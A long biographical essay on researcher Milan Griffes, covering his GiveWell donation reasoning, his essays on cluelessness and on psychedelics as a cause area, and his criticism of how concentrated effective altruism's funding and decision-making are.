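# Milan Griffes: from GiveWell research to independent criticism of effective altruism

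## Research work at GiveWell

Milan Griffes is a researcher, essayist and investor who has worked in and around the effective altruism movement since 2014. According to the career profile in NFX's *Milan Griffes*, he was a research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell from 2014 to 2016. He was then head of risk at the remittance company Sendwave until 2018, co-founder of the retreat business Atman until 2021, and a principal at the venture capital firm Lionheart Ventures from 2022 to 2026. During those later jobs, he also wrote essays on uncertainty and neglected causes, and criticism of how the movement is run.

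### Effective altruism and GiveWell

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Newspapers often introduce it with a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, as the Daily Herald did. Most people agree that you should save a child drowning in a pond even if it ruins your clothes, and Singer points out that children die of preventable causes all over the world. Unlike the rescuer, a donor cannot see where the help ends up, so charity evaluators try to find out. The movement's main public discussion site is the EA Forum, where members post and discuss essays.

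Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. The nonprofit researches charities and recommends the few it judges to do the most good per dollar. When Griffes worked there, its researchers looked for programmes with good evidence behind them, such as deworming or salt iodization. They then looked for charities that ran those programmes, had a strong track record and would discuss their shortcomings in public. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money GiveWell directed, explained these criteria for the 2014 giving season. A charity also needed room for more funding, meaning it could use extra money well. The charities mostly helped people alive at the time, which set this work apart from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

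The sums GiveWell directed were small by later standards. In a talk at Harvard, Hassenfeld estimated that donors had given about $13 million on GiveWell's recommendations in 2014 and would give $25 million in 2015 (The Harvard Crimson, 2015). He presumably excluded Good Ventures, which gave $25 million to a single charity in 2015. By October 2026, GiveWell expected to grant more than $1 billion within the year (GiveWell, *All Categories Blogs*).

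GiveWell compared charities using cost-effectiveness analysis, which estimates how much good a programme does per dollar from evidence and value judgements. The value judgements are hard to avoid because bednets prevent deaths from malaria, while much of the case for deworming rests on higher incomes later in life, so somebody has to decide how many income gains are worth one life. GiveWell let its employees decide separately. In GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations* (2014), Ben Rachbach, a colleague of Griffes, wrote that he would trade one life saved for a 25% rise in income for 8 people, whereas most staff wanted that rise for about 40. A deworming programme that raised 40 people's incomes by 25% would therefore count as one life saved for most of the staff and as five for Rachbach, even if they agreed on the medical evidence.

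In 2015 GiveWell encouraged all its staff to enter their own values in the model. Their answers showed a strong consensus that cash transfers were much less cost-effective than bednets or deworming. Hassenfeld, who had distrusted such models, wrote in GiveWell's *Staff members’ personal donations for giving season 2015* (2015) that this consensus had persuaded him to give the models more weight. But staff still disagreed on values, and Wiblin and Harris (2018) reported in *Finding the best charity requires estimating the unknowable* that the team's estimates of the value of preventing deaths at different ages spanned a fourfold range.

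In those years GiveWell also housed the early Open Philanthropy, the large EA-aligned funder now called Coefficient Giving. A note added in August 2014 to GiveWell's *The track record of policy-oriented philanthropy* records the change of name from GiveWell Labs to the Open Philanthropy Project. According to Alexander Berger, who worked for both GiveWell and the project, it took about half of GiveWell's annual budget of roughly $2 million. The two organisations have since separated, but GiveWell announced in December 2025 that Coefficient Giving had committed $175 million to opportunities GiveWell had identified.

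### What Griffes worked on

Griffes joined GiveWell while it was expanding its staff. In December 2014 he described himself as new to the organisation. That month's staff post listed entries in order of length of full-time employment, and his was second to last. Two public documents, one from each half of GiveWell, illustrate the work he did there.

*History of Philanthropy Case Study* (Griffes 2015), published on the GiveWell Blog in September 2015, summarises a report by Benjamin Soskis on what philanthropy had contributed to the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010. Open Philanthropy had commissioned a series of such studies to find out whether funders could take credit for major policy changes. Soskis looked first at the Atlantic Philanthropies' support for a campaign group, Health Care for America Now!, and then at several other foundations. He concluded that philanthropic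 money as a whole had been critical to the law's passage, but he could not work out how much any one funder had achieved, which is a problem for anyone who wants to estimate good done per dollar. Many participants thought the breadth and coordination of the effort were essential to its success, but these also made the separate contributions hard to tell apart. Griffes mostly summarises and quotes, and gives no verdict of his own.

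The other document, GiveWell's *Conversation with Roy Head and Will Snell, March 2, 2016* (2016), lists "Milan Griffes – Research Analyst, GiveWell" as a participant, alongside Natalie Crispin, a senior research analyst. They spoke with Development Media International (DMI), a charity that broadcasts health campaigns and had just finished a randomised trial of its radio work in Burkina Faso. Devex reported that GiveWell had examined DMI as a possible top charity in 2015, but added no top charities that year.

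Much of the call was about data for a cost-effectiveness analysis. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine planned to combine health facility records with survey data on how many people seek and receive treatment for malaria, diarrhoea and pneumonia. Its model would use these data to estimate the lives saved by the campaign and the cost of each year of healthy life gained. DMI already expected a smaller effect on deaths than it had first hoped. The participants also discussed room for more funding for a national campaign in Mozambique. DMI hoped for up to $500,000 from a government donor and could add about $500,000 of its own unrestricted money, most of which had come from donors GiveWell had influenced, leaving a gap of $1 million.

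GiveWell's *Notes from Research Conversations* explains that these notes summarise the main points of a conversation and that the people involved approve them before publication. The DMI notes record the charity's views, so they are good evidence of what Griffes's job involved but not of his own opinions. His two donation statements are better evidence of those.

### The December 2014 statement

GiveWell has published its employees' reasoning about their own giving every year since 2013, most recently in *Staff Members’ Personal Donations for Giving Season 2025* (2025). In 2014, taking part was voluntary, and participants could attend three meetings beforehand and read one another's drafts, so that year's entries are partly replies to each other.

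That year, GiveWell suggested that donors give 67% to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets; 13% to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households; and 13% to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) and 7% to the Deworm the World Initiative, both deworming groups. Griffes followed this split for his main giving, the share of income he had pledged as a member of Giving What We Can, except that he gave less to SCI and added ICCIDD, a salt-iodization group later renamed the Iodine Global Network. He did not publish the size of either change.

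He argued briefly against SCI, citing reservations about its organisational structure and questions about the evidence for deworming. Several colleagues had similar worries. Crispin, who had investigated SCI for years, wrote that GiveWell poorly understood how the group had spent money in the past and had trouble communicating with it about its plans. She still followed the official split, as did Josh Rosenberg, who thought that the very high estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming outweighed these problems. Rachbach gave SCI nothing. He estimated that it was about three times as cost-effective as cash, while most staff estimated five to ten times.

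Nobody besides Griffes picked out ICCIDD by name, though Eliza Scheffler gave a tenth of her donation to the charities GiveWell listed as "standouts", one rank below the top. He cited the dedication of ICCIDD's staff, the potential of salt iodization and the organisation's pressing need for money, and said that his own runs of the cost-effectiveness model consistently put its programme in a range comparable with SCI's. If two programmes are about equally cost-effective, moving some money away from the one with the weaker organisation is a modest step. Griffes presented it that way, adding that he had low confidence in his understanding of the charities compared with his co-workers.

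### Two models of donor behaviour

The rest of his entry discusses a problem that GiveWell (2014) had just called the "giver's dilemma" on its blog. Two donors, Alice and Bob, are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap, and the question is what Alice should do if she learns of Bob's plans.

Griffes saw two general ways for donors who share GiveWell's values to give. In "giving as if you controlled the entire pot", a donor follows the recommended split without using timing or private information. In "giving as a market", a donor looks for the best purchase available at the margin, and may wait until others have given and then decide based on which gaps remain.

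To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose a bednet charity can use exactly $100,000 more, and Alice and Bob each have $100,000 to give. Both rank bednets first, but Alice's second choice is deworming and Bob's is cash transfers. Both of those charities have plenty of room for more funding.

| What the donors do | Bednets | Deworming | Cash transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives as if controlling the pot | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
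| Bob fills the gap, Alice waits and then gives | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Neither looks, both give everything to bednets | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Each waits for the other all season | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If Alice and Bob both think about the joint $200,000, each sends half to bednets, which exactly closes the gap. If only Alice plays the market, bednets still get their $100,000, but deworming gains $50,000 and cash transfers lose $50,000. Bob paid for the thing they both wanted, which freed Alice to spend everything on her own second choice. This is what donors mean when they call money "fungible." If Alice and Bob had also agreed on the second choice, Alice's waiting would not have changed the totals. So among donors with the same values, the danger is mainly in the two bottom rows, where they fail to coordinate.

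Griffes saw merit in both models and did not choose between them, but some of his colleagues did. Timothy Telleen-Lawton thought donors should act as though others with similar goals were giving in the same way, and referred readers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about choices that someone else has already predicted. The bottom row of the table gives a reason to agree with him, since two donors who reason alike and both decide to wait will leave the gap open. Rachbach took the market view. He wanted SCI to receive a decent share of donations overall but felt no duty to supply it himself, so he gave $1,200 to GiveDirectly and the rest to the Against Malaria Foundation, where he thought one more dollar would do the most good.

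Donors could get round the problem by giving their money to GiveWell to regrant. If a charity had already reached its maximum target, GiveWell would send the funds to others that still had gaps. The problem is harder when one of the two donors is a foundation. A comment under a LessWrong essay by Benquo, a former GiveWell employee, quotes a proposal that a single "anchor" donor should cover about half of a gap and everyone else the other half, so that neither side would have an incentive to wait for the other. Griffes later criticised how few people controlled the movement's money, in forum comments collected in *All of Milan Griffes's Comments + Replies*.

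### Donations as signals

Griffes argued that he should stay close to GiveWell's split under either model. The pot model prescribes following the split. The market model gave him a reason to depart from it, because as an employee he probably knew more than an ordinary donor about which charities still needed money. But he thought the largest effect of his giving might be "the signal that my allocation sends". Outsiders who saw an employee give in a radically different way could conclude that he lacked confidence in GiveWell's process, had different values or intuitions, or cared more about optimising his own gift than about reassuring other donors. He thought the process was sound and mostly shared GiveWell's values, and he judged that a relatively consistent signal from the staff would do more good in the long run than perfecting one year's donation.

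The premise is plausible. If the staff post had moved a thousandth of the $13 million that Hassenfeld estimated for 2014, that would be $13,000, probably more than the part of a junior employee's gift that was in question. One reader commented on the following year's post that it had influenced his own giving.

Berger, like Griffes, treated his donation as a message to outsiders, but he wanted it to convey the uncertainty behind the recommendation. He had planned to follow the official split except for a tenth to GiveWell itself. After reading his colleagues' drafts and noticing how many of them were deferring, he deliberately moved further from the split. He settled on 70% for the Against Malaria Foundation, 10% each for SCI, GiveDirectly and GiveWell, and nothing for Deworm the World, to tell donors that "these are hard decisions and disagreements should be expected". Griffes's list of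 what a deviation might mean does not include this reading.

Berger's argument seems stronger. A donor who knows that employees conform to show confidence learns little from their conformity, because sincere agreement and solidarity look the same from outside. Open disagreement could also raise trust, though the evidence is only a comment under the 2015 post, in which a reader called it a tribute to GiveWell's culture that employees expressed views at odds with the "house view". And in 2014 Hassenfeld, the co-founder, had put 45% into GiveDirectly against the recommended 13%, so it is hard to believe that a new analyst's departures would have alarmed many people.

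Some points favor Griffes's side. Tyler Heishman, the only contributor newer than Griffes, also saw his own conformity as an important signal of confidence. Rebecca Raible reported another worry that staff had discussed, that an employee who disagrees with the split should ask whether the disagreement points to deeper flaws in the process. Griffes was also worried about radical departures, and Berger's were small. In practice, both men changed the split a little and published their reasons.

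### The December 2015 statement and his departure

A year later GiveWell's advice to individual donors was simpler. Its researchers had ranked the charities' funding gaps by priority, and Good Ventures filled those at the top. GiveWell advised individuals to give 100% to the Against Malaria Foundation, which still had a large gap. Berger estimated that averting a child's death through the foundation cost on the order of $3,000. Crispin welcomed the system because she could now support the best unfunded opportunity without guessing what other individuals would do. This removes much of the dilemma Griffes had left open.

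Griffes gave approximately 85% to the Against Malaria Foundation, 10% to GiveDirectly and 5% to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The Wikimedia gift was hardly a disagreement, since he called it payment for a service he used, as he had in 2014. Without it, the split is roughly 89 to 11. The real departure was the money for GiveDirectly, which he gave to support "the norm of cash transfers as a benchmark for other charitable giving", meaning that donors should ask whether any programme does more good than handing over the money.

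Others made the same exception that year. Rosenberg and Andrew Martin also gave GiveDirectly 10%, Raible planned to, and Berger gave 5%. Karnofsky was tempted but decided against it because he thought GiveDirectly already had ample support from Good Ventures and the Against Malaria Foundation's funding gap was more pressing. Sophie Monahan counted gifts to GiveDirectly as personal spending outside her giving budget. Karnofsky's objection looks right if the question is where one more dollar does the most good. But Griffes gave to support a norm, and a small donor may help sustain a norm even where the money is barely needed.

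He said he made his decision after taking part in the discussions about setting the allocation, looking carefully at the comparative cost-effectiveness analysis, and reading parts of GiveWell's reviews of the two charities to answer his own questions. He donated at once instead of waiting because he did not expect much better opportunities for individuals later and was persuaded that good done in the present "probably compounds over time". He did not return to the two models or the duty to send a consistent signal, and he did not mention SCI or ICCIDD.

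Griffes left GiveWell in 2016. He was still working there at the time of the DMI call on 2 March, and he started at Sendwave the same year, according to NFX, which doesn't give the month. In *Milan Griffes on EA blindspots*, Leech (2022) wrote that Griffes left to explore very neglected causes and, as far as Leech could tell, because he took cluelessness (being unable to say whether an action's total consequences are good or bad) unusually seriously.

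## Essays on cluelessness and psychedelics after GiveWell

The neglected causes Leech had in mind were psychedelics for mental health and "speculative moral enhancement", meaning untested ways of making people morally better. He added that taking cluelessness so seriously "makes it hard to be a simple analyst". Griffes's writing supports that guess only in part. In *Has your "EA worldview" changed over time?*, Kuhn (2019) asked forum members how their views had shifted. Griffes replied that he used to think little about cluelessness when comparing causes, but that it was now one of his main frameworks. He had also become more solidly longtermist after reading the philosophers Derek Parfit and Nick Beckstead. But he did not connect either change with leaving GiveWell. His first forum essay on cluelessness dates from November 2017, when he was working at Sendwave, so the interest may have grown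 after he left GiveWell.

### What cluelessness means

Suppose a donor buys bednets that save a child from dying of malaria. The child grows up, works and perhaps has children and grandchildren. A larger population might bring more ideas and faster economic growth, or more carbon emissions and pressure on land. Over centuries these effects could far outweigh the one life saved, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad on balance.

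This differs from ordinary uncertainty. A gambler does not know how a die will land but knows the odds, and can work out whether a bet is worth taking. It also differs from "simple" cluelessness, which the EA Forum's reference article *Cluelessness* illustrates with a woman called Amy, who stops in the street to chat with a friend. The delay changes who meets whom and when, and eventually a different child is conceived. That child could become a great benefactor or a tyrant, but so could the child who would otherwise have been born. Her evidence about both children is the same, so the possibilities cancel out and she can ignore them. Cluelessness is "complex" when there are some reasons to expect the distant effects to be good, others to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. The philosopher Hilary Greaves drew this distinction in a 2016 paper, also called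 "Cluelessness".

In an invented example, saving the child is worth 1 unit and the long-run effects are worth either plus or minus 1,000. At even odds, the long-run effects cancel out and the expected value is 1. If the chance of the good outcome is 51%, the expected value is 21, and if it is 49%, the expected value is −19. An analyst with no grounds for choosing between 49% and 51% cannot say whether the bednets do good overall, however strong the malaria trials are. This is a problem for anyone whose job is to compare charities by what they achieve per dollar.

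### "Doing good while clueless"

Griffes examined the problem in four EA Forum posts. In the first, "What consequences?", he argued that we have no clue about the net impact of many popular EA programmes. A month later he considered the reply that one should "just take the expected value", which in the example above means settling on a best guess between 49% and 51% and acting on it. In the third post, at the end of December 2017, he asked whether deliberate effort could make people less clueless. He concluded that they would remain meaningfully clueless about long-run effects for the foreseeable future.

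The last post, *Doing good while clueless* (Griffes 2018), takes that conclusion as given and asks what to do next. Griffes assumes that the far future matters a great deal and compares civilisation to a spacecraft whose occupants are looking for a star system to settle. The promising systems are all very far away, and the voyagers have no complete map. What they need is "steering capacity", which he divides into five attributes:

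- Intent is a clear idea of what they are looking for.
- Coordination is the ability to agree on where to go.
- Wisdom is the ability to recognise good destinations and real threats when they meet them.
- Capability is a craft powerful enough to get there.
- Predictive power is seeing far enough ahead to avoid obstacles.

He argues that every action has long-run consequences, many of them unknown, so the safest investment is in the people who will have to deal with them later. He concludes that programmes that mainly improve steering capacity matter more than those valued mainly for their immediate effects. He recommends backing many approaches at once, as Open Philanthropy did when it funded promising projects expecting most to fail. He adds that each approach should be reversible, because people who are unsure of an action's net effect should be able to undo it.

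Five kinds of work do well on this test. Research into what matters, such as how to compare human and animal lives, clarifies intent. Better governance helps people coordinate, and he wanted to repair existing institutions and try new ones, such as the economist Robin Hanson's "futarchy", which would use betting markets to choose policies. Forecasting projects improve foresight. Reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential) keeps the ship away from the largest obstacles. He also wanted more well-intentioned, highly capable people, and named the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, as one group working on this. He ranked understanding what matters and predictive power highest, but called that "a very weakly held view".

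Global health and animal welfare rank low in Griffes's framework. He did not reject them, but he wrote that their supporters would have to show some gain in steering capacity, because arguments from present benefits alone "are not competitive under this framework". Two years earlier, he had been helping GiveWell make those arguments. Animal welfare ranks even lower than global health because animals cannot help steer, though campaigns for them might widen people's moral concern. Griffes used the same reasoning in a later forum comment, where he favoured animal welfare over global health because he expected its "positive knock-on effects" to be far greater.

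Readers of the 2018 essay questioned its list of attributes. One thought that wisdom and predictive power were the same thing. Griffes answered that predictive power means seeing what is coming and wisdom means judging whether it is good or bad, though he agreed that the attributes were all entangled. Another reader asked the harder question of whether we need to be somewhat "clueful" already to become more so. This reader reasoned that if some undiscovered consideration could always reverse our judgement of an action, it could also reverse our judgement that an action makes future people wiser.

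### Buhler's objection

Jim Buhler's *Quick takeaways from Griffes’ Doing good while clueless* (2025), written in August 2024 and posted a year later, developed this worry into a general objection. In his view, Griffes assumes without argument that our knowledge of the future is merely incomplete, when beyond a certain point we may have none and no way to get any. If nobody can predict that far ahead, it is unclear how good intentions help, and they might even make things worse through some consideration that everyone has missed. Buhler concludes that cluelessness applies to the five attributes as much as to bednets.

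Griffes replied by asking which alternatives Buhler preferred. Buhler answered that he knew of none that were immune. He said most people would consider keeping the ship from being destroyed the best contender, but he had seen no convincing case that even this was good in the long run, and better prediction might turn out badly too. Griffes then asked how Buhler decided where to put his own effort. Buhler said he was looking for other ways to decide what to do when consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, gives no answer. He also wanted to reduce animal suffering in the short term, or to find robust ways of doing so.

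The questions do not answer the objection, since the lack of a better list does not make the five attributes reliable, but they do show the difficulty of accepting it. Buhler ends up favouring short-term relief of animal suffering, which Griffes had ranked low, and he needs something other than ordinary consequentialism to justify that choice. The best defence of Griffes is probably a reader's point from 2018 that people become less clueless about events as those events get closer. Capable people could then respond to each problem as it approached. But this only helps if many small corrections add up to a better long-term outcome, and Buhler doubts that anyone can know that they do.

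The wider dispute continued in 2025. In January, Anthony DiGiovanni posted an argument against "precise Bayesianism", roughly the view that a rational person should always settle on exact probabilities. His argument bears directly on Griffes's second essay. On the other side, the forum post *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* asks why impartial altruism would leave people more clueless than they are in other domains, where learning and planning seem to work. If the argument for cluelessness holds for every sufficiently ambitious goal, then even an agent that cared only about making paperclips would have to be clueless.

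### The case for psychedelics

*Doing good while clueless* has one sentence on psychedelics, in which Griffes suggested that they might treat stubborn depression and improve the intentions of capable people who had not reflected much on what matters. In May 2019 he made a full case for them in *Cash prizes for the best arguments against psychedelics being an EA cause area* (Griffes 2019). He thought psychedelic research and advocacy were about as promising as global health or reducing existential risk, and offered $400, $200 and $100 for the three most upvoted counterarguments.

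His long-term argument starts from cluelessness. Nobody can foresee the long-term future, but well-intentioned and capable people can correct errors along the way, so having more of them looks good in most scenarios. A psychedelic experience might make people more capable by reducing negative self-talk and other mental blocks. It might also improve their intentions, because users often report that their sense of self dissolves, which can change what they consider to be in their own interest. Griffes contrasted this with CFAR's workshops, which mostly teach concepts and techniques. He believed that emotional blocks held the EA community back more than a lack of technique did. As evidence he cited a 2019 survey of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, in which 17.4% reported a diagnosis of depression and 12.6% one of anxiety. Those figures suggest that mental illness is common among such readers,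 but they don't show whether it hinders their work more than missing skills do.

For donors who care mainly about people alive today, he argued that mental illness causes roughly as much suffering worldwide as poverty, and pointed to small trials of psychedelics for anxiety, depression, addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. He discussed in most detail a 2018 trial by Mithoefer and colleagues of MDMA with psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. Symptom scores fell by about 58 points in patients who took 75 mg and 44 points in those who took 125 mg, compared with 11 points in the placebo group, which took 30 mg. The effect size for the 75 mg group was 2.8, where 0.8 counts as large. But the confidence interval was 1.2 to 4.4, and the higher dose had the smaller effect, so the size of the benefit was very uncertain. Griffes added that relieving trauma might break a cycle in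 which abused children grow up to harm others.

He also thought psychedelic research was short of money. By his estimate, donors had committed about $40 million to it since 2000, less than Open Philanthropy's single grant of $55 million to establish CSET, a technology policy centre. He expected MDMA therapy to become a prescription medicine in the United States in 2021 or 2022, but it did not. According to Ecstatic Integration, a publication about psychedelics, donors and investors had bet hundreds of millions of dollars on approval and the bid failed, though approval would probably come eventually.

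### The prize debate

Gregory Lewis won the $400 with an argument that relied mostly on general scepticism about the evidence. According to the comments on *Cash prizes*, he distrusted a treatment that supposedly helped with so many conditions, and called it a "cure looking for a disease". The studies were small, believers in psychedelics had run most of them, and he expected the effects to shrink to the level of existing psychiatric drugs or lower, possibly to zero. He thought the evidence for improving healthy people was even weaker. Second prize went to a commenter who summarised a similar argument by Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex. Alexander declined the money.

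Griffes replied that doubts about early trials are a reason to pay for better ones. Lewis agreed that more trials were worthwhile as medical research, but not that the EA community should make them a priority. Carl Shulman then argued from base rates that many treatments look spectacular in a few small studies and most of them fail, so Griffes needed to explain why psychedelics were different from brain training or fad diets. Griffes put the chance that the benefits were real at 30–40%, because he thought large effects found in two or three small studies hold up about that often. He noted that 62% of the findings in one replication project had held up. Shulman thought the true figure for comparable treatments was lower. The replication project is weak support for Griffes, because it retested social science experiments from two leading journals, not medical treatments. He did not need good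 odds to justify a cheap trial, though. Shulman allowed that someone might systematically test every extravagant claim that was cheap to check, but psychedelics would then be one candidate among many.

Other objections concerned the long-term argument. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that changing the law or developing a medicine affects the whole population, when the aim was to help a small number of altruists. Kit, who won third prize, calculated that if the movement spent $50 million to bring a drug into use three years early, and 100 of its members became 5% more productive as a result, it would gain 15 extra years of work at about $3.3 million each. Kit would pay about $300,000 for each year. Griffes objected that far less than $50 million would make a difference. He also noted that Kit had assumed 10% of 1,000 long-term-focused members would benefit, while at least 34% of Slate Star Codex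 readers had a relevant condition or suspected they did. With 340 users, the plan would break even at a cost of about $15 million, so his corrections could have reversed the result. But Kit had chosen the other figures to be generous, and Griffes accepted the main point, that too few people worked on long-term problems for this benefit to justify the work on its own.

He then relied on the hope that psychedelics would bring more people into long-term work, for which he had little evidence. When the commenter Khorton asked why he expected this, he said he had to argue mostly from anecdote. He cited a 2018 study that found greater attachment to nature and less authoritarianism a week after treatment. He introduced it as evidence about healthy people, but the passage he quoted is about patients, and its statistics imply that there were only seven. He said a study of whether psychedelics make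 people more altruistic was among those he most wanted to see.

Holly Elmore's comment finished outside the top three, but Griffes thought it the best counterargument and also paid her a prize. She argued that his real goal was spirituality and that meditation was a safer route to it. Bad trips can be terrifying and cannot be stopped on demand, so responsible use requires screening and trained guides. Those safeguards remove much of a pill's advantage, which is that it is easy to provide to many people. Her point that a trip cannot be stopped also counts against psychedelics under Griffes's own rule that altruists should prefer reversible actions, though neither of them raised this.

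In July 2019 Griffes wrote that the debate had left him less excited about advocacy, such as state ballot initiatives, and more excited about research. He complained that almost nobody had engaged with his argument about trauma. He also judged the evidence for psychedelics to be about as strong as the evidence for deworming, with more trials but less scrutiny of each. He attributed the difference in support for the two partly to habit.

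### LessWrong and later posting

Griffes cross-posted both *Doing good while clueless* and the prize announcement to LessWrong, a discussion site centred on rationality. By February 2021 he described himself in *Some preliminaries and a claim* as "mostly active on Twitter" (Griffes 2021), but he kept posting on the EA Forum. The 20 most recent posts on his forum profile run from April 2020 to April 2025, and seven of them date from after 2021. He also kept commenting there at least until the exchange with Buhler, whose post went up in August 2025.

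The best received of those 20 posts, with 79 points, is his August 2022 entry for the Cause Exploration Prizes contest, which proposed jhana meditation, the practice of entering states of deep absorption, as a cause. In a later comment he wrote that the movement should find ways to "heal psychological wounds" and help people coordinate and see clearly. He thought CFAR had the right goal but that its approach was "obviously lacking". Cluelessness and mental health are both on the list of EA's blind spots that Leech reposted in 2022.

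## Criticism of effective altruism's institutions

### Who decides where the money goes

In *What's the best structure for optimal allocation of EA capital?*, published on 4 June 2019, Griffes (2019) put Open Philanthropy's share of all EA grantmaking in 2017 at 78.7%. The money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire couple who founded Good Ventures. Griffes thought this arrangement was largely a historical accident. The couple had become close to Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, and had delegated much of their giving to him and his staff.

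Griffes then estimated the share of EA capital that Karnofsky allocated in 2017. Assuming that Open Philanthropy granted 78.7% of the total and Karnofsky accounted for about 60% of its decisions, Griffes put his share at 47.2%, or $157.4 million. These figures imply that Open Philanthropy granted about $262 million that year, out of about $333 million for the whole movement.

He gave no source for the 60%, and the answer rises and falls in proportion to it:

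| Karnofsky's assumed share of decisions | Share of all EA capital | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9% | $26 million |
| 30% | 23.6% | $79 million |
| 60% (Griffes's assumption) | 47.2% | $157 million |
| 100% | 78.7% | $262 million |

Evan Gaensbauer, a forum member, called the estimate wildly too high. Griffes answered that he believed Karnofsky had final sign-off on all major grants, and tried 30% instead. He correctly calculated that this came to 23.6% of the movement's grants, but he gave the amount as $62.0 million instead of $78.7 million, which is half of the earlier $157.4 million. He seems to have taken 23.6% of Open Philanthropy's grants rather than the movement's. Gaensbauer replied that signing off is only the last part of a decision. That is a fair objection, but staff may also avoid proposing grants they expect Karnofsky to refuse, so it's hard to see how a single percentage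 could measure his influence.

Griffes said that the exact figure hardly mattered to his main point, that nobody had shown this structure to be the best one. That point relied only on Open Philanthropy's 78.7% share, which was also uncertain. Griffes had derived it from data that Peter Hurford had published for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and Hurford warned that the data left out some independent donors and groups such as Founders Pledge. If the missing donors gave another $150 million, Open Philanthropy's share would fall to about 54%, still a majority. Hurford also expected the share to be large.

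Griffes suggested three alternatives. Tuna and Moskovitz could split their giving equally between Open Philanthropy and a separate foundation, set aside 10% for grantmakers who look for "moonshots", or give large sums directly to EA Funds, where several teams of grantmakers distribute donors' money. He didn't claim that any of these would work better. Ozzie Gooen, another forum member, defended the existing arrangement, arguing that Open Philanthropy already paid for risky projects and gave money to others to regrant, and that a rival foundation would have to compete with it for a small pool of good staff. Another commenter proposed that Open Philanthropy hire more researchers, especially ones who disagreed with Karnofsky.

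By July, Griffes wanted Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures to commit a fixed amount each year to each of the EA Funds, because he was "quite bullish on diversifying grantmaker decision-making". Gooen doubted that the existing groups could use much more money well. By contrast, at GiveWell in 2014, Griffes had stayed close to the official split partly to show confidence in a central process.

The most upvoted reply, with 31 points to the post's 10, was about his tone. Denise Melchin wrote that Griffes made it sound as if the EA community owned the couple's money, which she found "presumptuous and off-putting". Griffes responded by citing Moskovitz's statement that he and Tuna were stewards of money that "belongs to the world", and recalled that a printout of the quotation behind that attitude had hung on the wall at GiveWell. This only partly answers Melchin. If the money belongs to the world,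 outsiders can reasonably ask whether its stewards are using it well, but the EA community still has no special claim to it.

MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the movement, later gave an account that supports Griffes's general picture. In *Decision making and decentralisation in EA*, he named 17 people, himself included, as the movement's senior figures. All of them had worked at Open Philanthropy or held senior positions at Effective Ventures, the charity that housed most movement-building work.

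### The 2022 list of blind spots

In March 2022, Leech reposted on the EA Forum a list of 22 possible blind spots that Griffes had just put on Twitter. Griffes thought the movement took some kinds of criticism very well but "basically can't hear" others. The items range from metaphysics to office culture, and Griffes mostly states his claims without arguing for them.

Nine items concern ethics and the mind. Some continue his earlier essays, such as the claim that cluelessness is a severe challenge to longtermism. He also argued that raising people's mental health far above the ordinary level could reduce existential risk because they would make better decisions. Two items are about power. He credited Ben Hoffman, another former GiveWell employee, with the point that people who seek more responsibility are also seeking more control over others, which makes real cooperation harder. Griffes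 also thought that most paths to the "Long Reflection" would be totalitarian. This is some longtermists' name for a period in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. The worry is understandable because somebody would have to stop everyone else from acting in the meantime.

Two items concern AI and nuclear risk. One is "understanding psychological valence as an input toward aligning AI", where valence means how good or bad an experience feels and aligning AI means making its goals fit human interests. The other is that nuclear safety is as important as AI alignment and plausibly contributes to AI risk "via overhang". In AI discussions, an overhang is usually a stock of resources that a new system could suddenly exploit. Griffes presumably meant that existing arsenals would make a dangerous AI more dangerous.

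Another eight items are about burnout, institutions and the kind of people the movement attracts. Griffes thought burnout and the lack of robust community institutions were severe problems with large knock-on effects, and he wanted more support for people in psychological crisis. He worried that members had similar personalities, which might limit how far EA's ideas could spread, and that the neighbouring rationality movement attracted too many "walking wounded". He also wrote that EA was right to want better decision-making in institutions but had not faced how politically radical this would be.

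The last three are about elite organisations. Griffes saw a growing divide between members with jobs at well-funded organisations and everyone else. He thought Open Philanthropy and the technology policy centre CSET were drifting towards the views of the institutions around them. He also accused Open Philanthropy and the careers charity 80,000 Hours of managing their image in ways that discouraged internal criticism. He said grants from the Future Fund, a new fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, might help internal critics, but he was sceptical.

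When a reader asked for more on four of the items, Griffes expanded on his view of institutions. He argued that large bureaucracies resist improvement by default, because improving an organisation means changing it and few changes leave everyone better off. Much of this resistance, he said, is informal and needs no coordination. As an example, he argued that The New York Times had moved against Scott Alexander's blog because the blog's rising influence felt threatening. That is a guess about the paper's motives and weak support for a general rule. He gave a more modest example of drift: CSET works among Washington think tanks, so wearing a suit starts to seem like a good idea, while Open Philanthropy deals with mainstream foundations and was starting to give in more mainstream ways.

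Leech disagreed that most of the 22 points were being wrongly ignored or were not improving at all, but thought that most deserved somewhat more attention. He gave verdicts on exactly half of them:

| Group | Important and neglected | Curious about | Wrong or rightly ignored | No individual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and mind | Totalitarian paths to the Long Reflection | Mental health and existential risk | Virtue ethics and neo-Taoism; metaphysics of psychedelics | Consciousness research; responsibility as control; understanding reality; cluelessness; Buddhist practice |
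| AI and nuclear risk | Nuclear safety | | | Valence in AI alignment |
| Burnout and institutions | Burnout; similar personalities | Falling birth rates | Sympathy for neoliberalism; politics as role-play | Political effects of reform; crisis support; the "walking wounded" |
| Elite organisations and image | | Divide between elite and outsiders | | Drift in worldview; image management |

Three of the four points he thought important, on nuclear safety, burnout and similar personalities, can be investigated with ordinary evidence. The rejected points are mostly broad philosophical or political outlooks that would be hard to turn into a project.

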